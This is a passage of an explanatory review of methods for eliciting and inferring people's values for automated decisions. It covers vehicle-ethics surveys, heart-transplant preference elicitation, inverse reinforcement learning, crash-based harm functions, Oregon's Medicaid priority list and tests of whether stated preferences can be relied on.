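- how much of a full life the victim had already had
- whether the vehicle broke the law
- environmental harm

The pilot study had suggested that physical harm would outweigh everything else, so in the main experiment Gros and colleagues never paired an action that led to at most a minor injury with one that led to serious injury or death. They fitted one multinomial logit model to the mild cases and another to the severe ones, and added a rule that the vehicle must always prefer a mild case to a severe one. The rule may be sensible, but it settles the most important trade-off in the utility function, and the researchers chose it themselves rather than deriving it from participants' choices in that experiment.

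Gros and colleagues' models predicted 63.8 percent of choices correctly, about 14 percentage points better than chance. Chance was 50 percent, as the researchers acknowledged, even though the questions had three possible answers. They had left out the 3.4 percent of answers in which people chose neither action, and their models could only predict one action or the other. Across five tests, each on a different fifth of the data, accuracy ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 percent.

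Part of the shortfall is unavoidable when one set of weights has to serve everyone. Gros and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, and found a value of 0.29. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, two participants facing the same question disagreed roughly 35 percent of the time. Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would then be right no more than about 77 percent of the time. The 63.8 percent result looks better compared with that maximum, but a vehicle using these weights would still often act against the wishes of many of the people who supplied them.

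The individual coefficients are less trustworthy than the overall accuracy. In the severe cases, death scored 1.15 lower than serious injury, while a severe traffic violation scored 1.87 lower than obeying the law. Taken literally, these coefficients imply that the vehicle should let a serious injury become a death if this avoids a severe violation. It is hard to believe that participants wanted this, because all of them said that physical harm should always count, while only 13 percent said the same of legality and 21 percent said legality should never count. The most likely explanation is that the data were not enough to separate the effects of different attributes. In this model, 13 pairs of coefficients had correlations above 0.8, so raising one coefficient in a pair and adjusting the other would hardly have changed the fit. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged the worst of these before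 they tested accuracy.

Comparisons between the two models also need care because each model measures utility in units of its own noise, so larger coefficients may only mean that people answered more predictably. Gros and colleagues concluded that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. The coefficient for harming someone with no responsibility for the danger was −1.90 in severe cases and −0.72 in mild ones. Comparing ratios within each model is safer. Relative to a severe traffic violation, responsibility counted about 1.4 times as much in severe cases as in mild ones, compared with 2.6 times using the raw coefficients.

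Choices can also reveal priorities that people are uneasy about. Participants favoured sparing younger victims in their answers, but many doubted that this was justifiable, and some said they might answer differently if asked again. Only 19 percent thought the six attributes fully covered the decision. Gros and colleagues plan to show people the vehicle's decisions in simulations, explain the reasons for them, and revise the function if people object. Until then, the weights describe how a group of mostly students answered a questionnaire, and nobody has endorsed them as priorities for a vehicle.

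### Asking about ends instead of means

The kidney and vehicle studies both asked people to judge individual cases. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this is the wrong kind of question for organ allocation. Someone who gives a heart to the sicker of two patients may want fewer people to die while waiting. Whether treating the sickest first achieves that is a factual question that comparisons of patients cannot answer, as Alvin Roth had pointed out about AHP.

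Zilberstein and colleagues therefore asked people to compare results for the whole system. In one question, option A gained an average of 9.7 years of life per donor heart, and 53.5 percent of the patients who got no transplant survived their first year on the waiting list. Option B gained 10.4 years and 67.4 percent survived, but slightly fewer patients received a transplant within a year, and among patients from disadvantaged communities the share who did was 57.2 percent instead of 62.6. The screen also converted the percentages into numbers of people, such as 692 fewer deaths a year under option B. Participants could choose A, choose B, or say that it was too close to call. Given the participants' weights, a computer could then search for the allocation policy that scored highest under those weights.

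This is a better way to find out what people want a system to achieve, and it gives the program something to optimise directly. But it assumes that people care only about totals. In the US kidney exercise, many participants gave priority to past living donors, and some may have felt that donors had earned it, whatever the effect on survival. The six outcomes in the heart study cannot represent that view, or the view that it is unfair to pass over a particular patient who has waited for years.

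### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

In the kidney and vehicle studies, the researchers fixed the questions in advance. Zilberstein and colleagues used a two-phase method of active elicitation, in which a program picks each question based on the answers so far.

The first phase uses cutting planes, so each answer rules out some of the possible weights. In the liver example, the weight on urgency could initially be anything from 0 to 1. Patients A and B tie at a weight of 0.42, so if the surgeon chooses A, the program can discard everything below 0.42. The next question should split the remaining range, so the program constructs two patients who would tie at its midpoint, about 0.71. With six weights, the program similarly finds a central point among the combinations that are still possible. It then constructs two options that would tie at that point and that differ in the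 direction where the weights are least certain.

Cutting is fast at first but can stall, and there is no guarantee of how many questions it will take. After 30 questions the program therefore switches to sieving. It holds a list of millions of possible results for the system, each a set of six scores whose squares add up to 1. On such a list, a person's favourite is the set of scores in the same proportions as their weights. Somebody with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, would like scores of 0.83 and 0.55 best. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights, and the program searches for it as follows:

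1. It discards every candidate that the answers from the first phase have already ruled out.
2. It draws a small random sample of the rest and asks enough paired questions to put the sample in order.
3. It works out which other candidates could not beat the top one under any weights that fit this order, and discards them.
4. It repeats the last two steps until only a few candidates remain, and then asks about those.

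Zilberstein and colleagues proved a limit on the expected number of questions, assuming that people answer without error and their utility is a weighted sum. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. They also proved that if utilities can take any form in which more of a good is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best result for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

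Active elicitation is vulnerable to the errors that real people make. A mistake in an early answer can rule out the person's true weights, and the method will then search in the wrong place. The program tolerates only very small mistakes. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined method was much more robust to noise than a rival that needs about as many questions, but its error still grew to as much as 0.35 at the highest noise level, against a target of 0.05.

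Twenty-six people completed the study, and another 22 quit after about eight questions on average. Those who finished needed an average of 39.8 questions, with a range from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more randomly chosen questions so that the researchers could test the fitted weights on answers not used to fit them.

The weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers exactly. They almost never predicted "too close to call", one of the three possible answers, because a weighted sum rarely produces an exact tie. Without the 12 "too close to call" answers, the figure is 80.0 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 63.8 percent for automated vehicles. It is probably higher mainly because each person in the heart study had their own weights, so disagreement between people did not count as error. Most of the wrong predictions were off by less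 than 0.1 in utility, and when the researchers counted these as correct, agreement rose from 75.8 to 91.2 percent.

They also checked whether a weighted sum was too simple. The researchers gave three language models the answers of thirteen participants, along with the participants' written explanations for some of their choices. The language models could in principle pick up thresholds or exceptions. The best one predicted 79.2 percent of the test answers, and the weighted sums predicted 82.3 percent. The difference is about four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small, so this is only mild support for the weighted sum.

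### Judging a policy by the utility it was built to maximise

The researchers averaged the participants' weights, which is one of several ways to combine them. Each weight refers to a move across the whole of its range:

| Outcome | Range, worst to best | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list without a transplant | 50 to 100% | 0.28 |
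| Transplant within a year of joining the list | 40 to 100% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 |
| Distance travelled per heart | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 |

Together, the ranges and weights give rates of exchange. One more year of life per heart is worth nearly four percentage points of survival on the waiting list, and 100 fewer miles per heart are worth about two months of life. The weights varied widely around their averages. The weight on waiting-list survival, for example, had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

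Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a program to allocate hearts to maximise this utility. They tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current US policy, a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient with the most predicted years to gain, and a hindsight optimum calculated with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive.

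| Policy | Years gained per heart | Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | Miles per heart | Elicited utility | Share of hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Greedy | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 0.92 |
| Optimised for the elicited weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Hindsight optimum | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 1.00 |

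Both policies are scored by the elicited utility itself. The optimised policy scores 0.95 and the current policy 0.66, but the first was trained to score well on this measure, while the designers of the second never saw it. The result shows that a computer can find a policy that serves a given set of weights well, but it is not independent evidence that the weights are right.

The ratios also depend on where each scale starts, because a utility function has no natural zero. If the researchers had counted waiting-list survival from 80 percent instead of 50, at the same value per percentage point, preferences would be the same, but the current policy would score 0.47 and the optimised one 0.92. It is sounder to measure how much of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum each alternative closes, which is 84 percent for the optimised policy and 77 percent for the greedy policy.

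The greedy policy does this well without using anybody's weights. About nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain over current policy comes from years of life, which the greedy policy also targets. The elicited weights do affect who benefits. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised one yields about a tenth of a year of life less per heart, but raises the transplant rate by more than five percentage points for disadvantaged communities and by about three for hard-to-match patients.

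The choice of whose weights to use therefore matters most for the patients in those two groups. The researchers circulated the survey in academic communities, and 14 of the 26 people who completed it had doctorates. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is about the number of large heart-transplant centres in the United States, but this does not make the respondents representative of surgeons, patients or the public.

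The years of life are also forecasts from statistical models of survival, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The greedy and optimised policies select patients partly because these models predict large gains, and the simulation then counts the predicted gains as the policies' results. If the models overestimate the gains for some kinds of patient, both policies will tend to choose those patients, and their advantage over current policy will look larger than it is.

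## Inferring utilities from recorded decisions and measured outcomes

The surgeon's answers about invented patients have no consequences, which is one reason to distrust them. The hospital also has a log of its transplant committee's decisions about real patients and records of how those patients fared. An analyst can estimate weights from the log with the same logit formula used for survey answers, but no longer controls which cases come up or what the committee knew about them.

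### Weights from a log of decisions

Suppose the log contains 200 cases in which the committee chose between two patients. One of them always stood to gain more years of life but was 300 miles further from the donor. In half the cases this patient's lead was five years, and the committee chose this patient 73 times out of 100. In the other half the lead was ten years, and the committee chose this patient 95 times out of 100. The logarithms of the odds are ln(73/27) = 0.99 and ln(95/5) = 2.94. With b as the effect of five more years and d as the effect of 300 more miles, the analyst has two equations:

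- b − d = 0.99
- 2b − d = 2.94

The solution is b ≈ 1.95 and d ≈ 0.96. The committee acted as though 300 extra miles offset about two and a half years of life, although its members may never have thought in those terms.

Suppose the committee also favoured patients with good insurance, perhaps because it pays for follow-up care, but the log does not record insurance. The table shows three committees whose logs would differ only by chance.

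| Who had the better insurance | Effect of five more years | Effect of 300 more miles | Effect of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance played no part | 1.95 | 0.96 | 0 |
| The patient with more to gain, in all 200 cases | 1.95 | 1.96 | 1 |
| The patient with more to gain, but only when the lead was ten years | 0.95 | about 0 | 1 |

The analyst would report 1.95 and 0.96 for all three committees. For the committee in the second row, this makes distance look half as important as it was, because the distant patients also had the advantage of insurance. The committee in the third row did not care about distance, and about half of its apparent concern for years of life was a preference for insured patients.

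A longer log of the same two kinds of case would not help. Adding a column for insurance might not help either, because in the second row the distant patient is always the insured one. The analyst would need cases in which distance and insurance don't go together, such as well-insured patients who live nearby. A survey designer can invent such cases, but a log includes them only if they occurred.

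*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists commonly attribute the apparent randomness of recorded choices to facts like these, which the decision-maker knew but the analyst does not. But the simple formula also assumes that the unrecorded facts are unrelated to the recorded ones, which is false in the insurance example.

The case for estimating utilities, rather than having a program imitate the committee directly, is that utilities can be applied to situations the log does not contain. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past records cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax. They used these estimates to calculate that a lower tax on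 cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The committee's cases were separate choices, but many decisions make sense only as part of a sequence. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's behaviour over time to infer the reward that the agent seems to pursue. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The reward is a number that the agent earns at each step, and the analyst assumes that the agent tries to maximise the expected total.

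Take a surgeon whose patient has been offered a liver in poor condition. She can accept it or wait for a better one. In 80 percent of such cases a good liver arrives in time, and in 20 percent the patient dies first. The surgeon waits. An analyst could infer her rewards as follows:

1. List the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each later situation.
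2. Write the value of each action in terms of the unknown rewards. If death counts as 0, a good liver as g and a poor one as m, waiting is worth 0.8g and accepting is worth m.
3. Assume that the surgeon took the better action, so 0.8g is at least as large as m.
4. Choose one set of rewards from all those that satisfy this condition.

Ng and Russell proved a general version of the third step. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the observation that the reward for the present situation is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison. The observed behaviour is optimal if and only if this holds in every situation s, for every action the agent could have taken instead:

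sum over s' of P(s' | s, chosen action) × V(s') ≥ sum over s' of P(s' | s, other action) × V(s')

Here s' is the next situation, and V(s') is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it carries on as observed.

The fourth step is the weak one because the surgeon's decision fits many different values. If g is 1, m could be anything from 0 to 0.8. Both g and m could also be 0, because a reward of zero for everything satisfies the condition whatever the agent does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore added a second requirement, which favours rewards that clearly separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives. If all values must lie between 0 and 1, the clearest separation in this example comes from setting g to 1 and m to 0. The inferred values would then imply that a poor liver is no better than death, which the surgeon almost certainly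 does not believe.

Observing her in other circumstances narrows the range. If she accepts a poor liver whenever the chance of a good one falls to 60 percent, m must be between 0.6 and 0.8. But some ambiguity is harder to remove. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour.

For instance, suppose one reward function gives 10 points for each transplant and nothing for anything else. A second gives 4 points when a patient joins the waiting list and 6 for the transplant, and subtracts 4 if the patient dies on the list. If later points count as much as earlier ones, both functions give a total of 10 points for a patient who joins the list and receives a liver, and 0 for one who joins and dies. They therefore lead to the same decisions, although only the second appears to treat a death on the list as a loss. The same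 would be true if the second function gave 9 points for joining and 1 for the transplant, and subtracted 9 for a death on the list.

Analysts can get a unique answer by adding a convention, and economists often set the reward for one action, such as waiting, to zero in every situation. This is harmless only if the agent uses the whole function and each action still has the same chances of leading to each result. The other rewards shift to make up for the fixed zero, by amounts that depend on those chances, so the function could recommend the wrong decisions if good livers became more common. The penalty for a death would also be an arbitrary number if a designer copied it from the function into another program.

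How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the rewards are for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that if the aim is to imitate people, the inferred rewards do not have to match their real intentions. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Those routes can be good even if the parameters don't capture why people chose theirs, but an agent meant to act on people's values in new situations needs rewards that do.

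### Goals and mistakes

So far the analyst has assumed that people do what is best for their goals, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be learned without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone.

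Suppose a surgeon always gives the liver to the patient who would gain the most years of life. At least three pairs fit:

- She wants patients to live longer, and always takes the best action for that goal.
- She wants patients to die sooner, and always takes the worst action for that goal.
- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed habit of choosing the patient with the most years to gain.

All three predict the same decision in every possible case, so watching her for longer cannot separate them. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this result trivial, but its consequences are serious. Whatever an AI system does on her behalf, its shortfall under some reward function that fits her behaviour would be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

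Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring simpler explanations does not help the observer identify the surgeon's goal, even though the perfectly anti-rational surgeon may seem a contrived explanation. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the anti-rational surgeon is the program for the rational one with two minus signs added, one on the goal and one on the planner, so it is almost equally short. The program for the surgeon with a fixed habit is about as short as any can be, because it contains little besides the behaviour itself.

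A realistic account of a human would be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A realistic planner has to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias. A rule that favours short programs would therefore tend to reject the realistic account.

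The argument about minus signs is hard to dispute if the programming language can express a negative briefly. The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported mostly with qualitative evidence. Any designer would rule out the anti-rational surgeon, but only by assumption, and less extreme versions of the problem are common. Suppose a surgeon rarely accepts livers from more than 300 miles away. She may want to keep costs down, or she may overestimate how much a long journey damages a liver. A program that served her goals would take costs into account in the first case and correct her mistake in the second, but the designer can't tell from the log which case applies.

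*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, and examines which actions past behaviour leaves possible under new conditions. The surgeon who worried about damage and the one who worried about costs could have identical records until a new machine kept livers fresh on long journeys. Then only the first would start to accept distant livers.

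Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. The usual one is that people are more likely to choose options that better serve their goals. This excludes the possibility that the surgeon is anti-rational, but it also counts any mistake she makes regularly as a preference. An analyst could instead assume that her decisions were sound when the committee had discussed a case at length, and look for errors in the rest. Or the analyst could ask her which decisions she regrets, and count her answers as evidence.

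Asking her relies on stated preferences again, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's aims and errors from behaviour, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions.

### Models of behaviour that are slightly wrong

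Every practical method adopts some model of how goals lead to behaviour, and the model is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate examine how far a person can depart from three standard models, one of perfect choice and two of noisy choice, before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, despite plenty of evidence against both assumptions.

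A moderate error about what someone believes can produce a large error about what she values. Suppose the surgeon is equally likely to accept a poor liver or wait when the true chance of a good one is 60 percent. The analyst concludes that a poor liver is worth 0.6 of a good one. But if she always overestimates the chance by 20 percentage points, she believed it was 80 percent, and a poor liver is worth 0.8 of a good one to her. The analyst would estimate the loss from settling for a poor liver at 0.4, twice its true size.

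Mistakes about which options were available can be worse. Freedman and colleagues, cited by Skalse and Abate, showed that they are sometimes catastrophic. If a patient had a fever on the night a liver arrived, the committee could not have chosen her. If the log still lists her as a candidate, the committee seems to have passed over someone who stood to gain many years of life, and the model will lower its weight on years of life. Skalse and Abate also cite Chan and colleagues, who confirmed in experiments that a wrong model can lead to large errors but found that the errors shrink as the model improves.

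*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not choose in the way a model assumes, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be the reward they were pursuing. The output may give the analyst no sign of this. The paper's error bounds cover only estimation errors within the assumed model, so a narrow margin of error on a weight is not evidence that the model is right.

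### Harm functions from crash records

An analyst using measured outcomes does not have to guess what anyone was trying to achieve. Automated vehicles are a good test of this approach because governments keep detailed records of crashes and the resulting injuries. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses US crash records to build a harm function, which scores a possible collision from 0 (no harm to people) to 1 (the greatest possible harm).

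The function first calculates how abruptly a crash would change the speed of road user A in a collision with B. It uses their masses m, their speeds v and the angle α between their directions of travel:

Δv = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α)

If a car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a pedestrian of 80 kilograms who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 47 kilometres an hour and the car's by less than 3. A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

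H = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 − c1·Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated c0, c1 and c_area (which depends on the part of the vehicle that is hit) from the crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They chose the values so that H matches the probability of a serious or worse injury, defined as grade 3 or higher on a standard medical scale.

Researchers can determine from the records how quickly the risk of serious injury rises with speed, and later crashes can show that an estimate was wrong, but the records don't establish what should count as harm. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but their use of a single threshold makes the vehicle treat the two as equal. Two collisions with the same chance of serious injury get the same score even if one is much more likely to kill,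 and the chance of a minor injury does not count at all.

They also excluded age and gender, in line with the recommendations of ethics committees and the law in many countries. Age would probably have improved the forecasts, since older people are more easily injured. Here a value judgment limited how the designers used the data.

The planning program multiplies harm by the probability of a collision to get a risk for each road user, and then compares the paths the vehicle could take. Its cost function combines several principles, including keeping the average risk low and keeping the differences between people's risks small. With just these two principles, a choice between two paths might look like this:

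| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Further from the cyclist | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

If only the average matters, the vehicle passes close to the cyclist. If the difference matters as much as the average, passing close totals 0.07 and keeping its distance totals 0.04, so the vehicle keeps its distance. The decision changes when the weight on equality reaches a quarter of the weight on average risk. Crash records cannot show whether equality should get that much weight.

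Geisslinger and colleagues left open these weights and the maximum risk the vehicle may normally take, and wrote that they should come from a "social consensus". For their tests they gave the principles equal weight. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the highest risks to other road users were much lower than with a selfish program that protected only its own passengers, while the passengers' risks were similar. The improvement for pedestrians and cyclists was smaller when measured by harm in the simulated accidents, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents. They did not test the principle that people who create a danger should receive less protection, because the simulated road users could not react to the vehicle.

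### Measures of health and wellbeing

Transplant records show who survived and for how long. If the hospital also wants to count how well patients lived, it needs a scale that makes different health problems comparable. One such scale is the Quality of Well-Being Scale, which *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a congressional evaluation, describes in detail. It starts from 1 for perfect health and subtracts an amount for the patient's worst symptom and for limits on mobility, physical activity and social activity. Someone with a bad cough who spends most of the day in bed and cannot work, but can still wash and dress, scores:

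1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605

A year in this condition counts as 0.605 of a "well-year", also called a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). An analyst can compare treatments for unrelated diseases by dividing each treatment's cost by the well-years it adds.

Doctors can observe whether a patient has a cough, but the 0.257 comes from a survey. In 1974 and 1975, interviewers asked 866 residents of the San Diego area to rate descriptions of people in various states of health, and researchers estimated the amounts from the answers. A hospital that used only measured outcomes, and measured them in well-years, would still be relying on these residents' stated preferences.

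Some of the amounts are hard to accept. The scale subtracts 0.101 for wearing glasses or contact lenses, so ten people who wear glasses for a year lose 1.01 well-years between them, slightly more than one person in perfect health loses by dying a year early. A doctor can ignore this when comparing two treatments for heart disease, but it matters much more when a government uses such a scale to rank eye care against heart surgery.

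### The Oregon ranking

Oregon attempted a ranking of this kind for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. In 1989 its legislature created a Health Services Commission to rank medical services, so that the state could cover more people by dropping the least important treatments. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, describe the work from the staff's perspective. The commission had eleven members, five of them physicians. It divided medicine into pairs, each with a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and surgery to remove the appendix.

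For each pair, the commission needed to know how much the treatment helped. Published studies covered too few treatments, so hundreds of specialists drew on their clinical experience to estimate the likely results with and without treatment. The commission also held twelve public hearings and about fifty focus groups, and had interviewers telephone 1,001 residents to ask how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. It then used a formula to combine the costs, expected results and survey ratings into a cost per unit of benefit, and ranked the pairs by that cost.

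The commissioners rejected the resulting list in 1990 because it conflicted with every commissioner's judgment. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Baron and Ubel (2001) note in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal if untreated, ranked close to caps for damaged teeth.

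In Baron and Ubel's example, one treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, while another costs $10,000 and yields one QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally on cost-effectiveness, although the first does very little for any one patient.

DiPrete and Coffman drew the lesson that such a formula can measure what it costs to treat a condition but not how important it is to treat it. This goes too far. The survey ratings were in the formula precisely to measure importance, so the commission's experience may show only that it measured importance badly. Other researchers have offered several explanations:

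- People want to rescue those in immediate danger of death, even when the same money would produce more benefit elsewhere. David Hadorn argued that the list failed for this reason.
- Rating scales exaggerate minor problems. In one study, people rated life with a small and mostly painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100, which makes it about a twelfth as bad as death.
- People judging a finished list pay too little attention to cost. Baron and Ubel tested this by showing 70 people a ranking based on their own ratings, which had taken cost into account. The 47 who changed anything tended to move expensive treatments up, but the average correlation was only 0.11.
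- The data were poor.

The best evidence supports the last explanation. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and +0.39 for the list that replaced it in 1991. The formula's ranking was thus unrelated to the published estimates, and the commissioners' judgment brought the list closer to them. Oregon's experience is therefore weak evidence that people reject cost-effectiveness as a principle, since the list they rejected did not follow it. The other explanations may still account for part of the reaction, because even accurate data would sometimes rank a cheap treatment for a minor problem above an expensive one that saves lives.

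For the 1991 list, the commission abandoned the formula. It sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories mainly by what the public had told it, starting with treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery. It ordered the pairs within each category by effectiveness and cost, then moved individual pairs "by hand" where the result still seemed wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the list began with treatment for bacterial pneumonia and ended with treatment for babies born without brains.

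The state proposed to pay for the top 587 of 709 pairs. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged the list as a whole neither irrational nor discriminatory (*OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal*, 1992). It also found that the order ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgment, because information on outcomes was "entirely inadequate" for ranking all of medicine scientifically. The office added that a single pair could include patients with very good and very poor prospects, so even perfectly accurate averages would have been wrong for many individuals.

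Oregon needed federal permission, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it in August 1992. According to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), the main reason was discrimination against disabled people, which violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. DiPrete and Coffman explain that federal lawyers suspected that the public's ratings reflected prejudice about life with a disability. The commission had to remove the telephone survey and could use only two objective factors, the cost of a treatment and whether it prevented death. The commissioners therefore relied more on their own judgment. Much of what the public had said at meetings and in the survey still influenced the list through their decisions, but outsiders could no longer see how much it counted.

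Oregon has used a ranked list since 1994, but the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* reports that federal officials have told the state to phase it out by January 1, 2027. In 2006 the commission went back to a formula, this time with explicit category weights, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. The formula multiplies the category's weight by scores for the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical care, and uses cost only to break ties. According to the State of Oregon, the commission then had to correct fewer than 5 percent of the entries by hand.

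## Testing whether answers and records can be relied on

The hospital can now get a weight for urgency from the surgeon's comparisons, from her choices between invented patients, or from the committee's log. Each method will produce a number even if she was tired, the questions confused her or the log left out something important. Six tests help to show whether the number is worth using:

| Test | Sign of failure |
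|---|---|
| Repeat a question in the same sitting | She gives a different answer |
| Include a pair in which one patient is better on every attribute | She picks the worse patient |
| Predict answers that the analyst did not use to fit the weights | The predictions are little better than guessing |
| Ask again after several days | Her answers or her fitted weights have shifted |
| Compare what she says with what she does | The two imply different weights |
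| Refit the same answers under other assumptions | The weights change a lot |

Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a person who looked only at the patients' ages could pass the first four tests.

### Repeated questions and dominance checks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a survey about who should get a kidney, used the first two tests. People saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order so that people could not simply repeat what they remembered.

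Two other pairs were dominance checks. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life with no chance of rejecting the kidney, while the second would gain nothing and was certain to reject it. Of the 1,410 participants, 183 failed at least one check, and the researchers excluded them. Such a check works only if everyone agrees which end of each scale is better. Someone who picks a patient with fewer working hours ahead may think that working hours are irrelevant.

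Repeating questions also shows how accurate any model could be. If the surgeon gives her usual answer to a hard question nine times out of ten, no model can predict more than about 90 percent of her answers to questions like it. A model that predicts 85 percent of them correctly therefore has little room to improve.

### Predicting answers the model has not seen

For the vehicle and heart-transplant surveys, the analysts measured accuracy on answers they had not used to fit the weights. A model can closely match the answers it was fitted to and still predict other answers poorly.

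In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), participants judged 40 pairs of kidney patients and could choose either patient or flip a coin. The researchers fitted several models to 20 of each person's answers and tested them on the other 20. For the median participant, a neural network gave an average probability of about 96 percent to the answers it had trained on, but only 32 percent to the others, slightly below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options. The network had memorised the training answers without learning a pattern that held for the others. A simple weighted-sum model scored 43 percent on the first set and 41 percent on the second.

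The answers set aside for testing must come from a later sitting to check whether the surgeon will think differently next month, and from other people to check whether the weights suit anyone else.

### Rules that weights cannot express

A weighted sum can predict people's choices well without describing how they decide. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about which patients they would give a kidney to and why. Many said that weighting each attribute came closest to what they did, but they could say only which attributes counted for more, not how much more.

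Half of the participants used thresholds or other uneven scales. Some counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, because they had been told that dialysis patients live about that long on average. Others cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Two thought dependent children mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

Keswani and colleagues treat these rules as evidence against linear models, and they are right about models that multiply each raw number by a fixed weight. The additive form is more flexible because the designer can score waiting time as zero up to five years, or replace "number of dependants" with "has a young child".

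Another common rule is a more serious problem. Several participants ignored small differences. One looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose the surgeon does the same and counts a lead of less than four years as close:

| Patient | Years gained | Children |
|---|---|---|
| F | 16 | 0 |
| G | 13 | 1 |
| H | 10 | 2 |

She chooses G over F and H over G, because in each pair the years are close and the patient she chooses has more children. But she chooses F over H, because six years is a large lead. Her choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so any utility function will contradict at least one of them. She might correct herself on seeing all three patients together, or she might defend the rule because she distrusts forecasts that differ by only three years.

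The interviews are better evidence of which kinds of rules people use than of how common each rule is. People's explanations may also be tidier than the thinking behind their choices.

### When people would rather not choose

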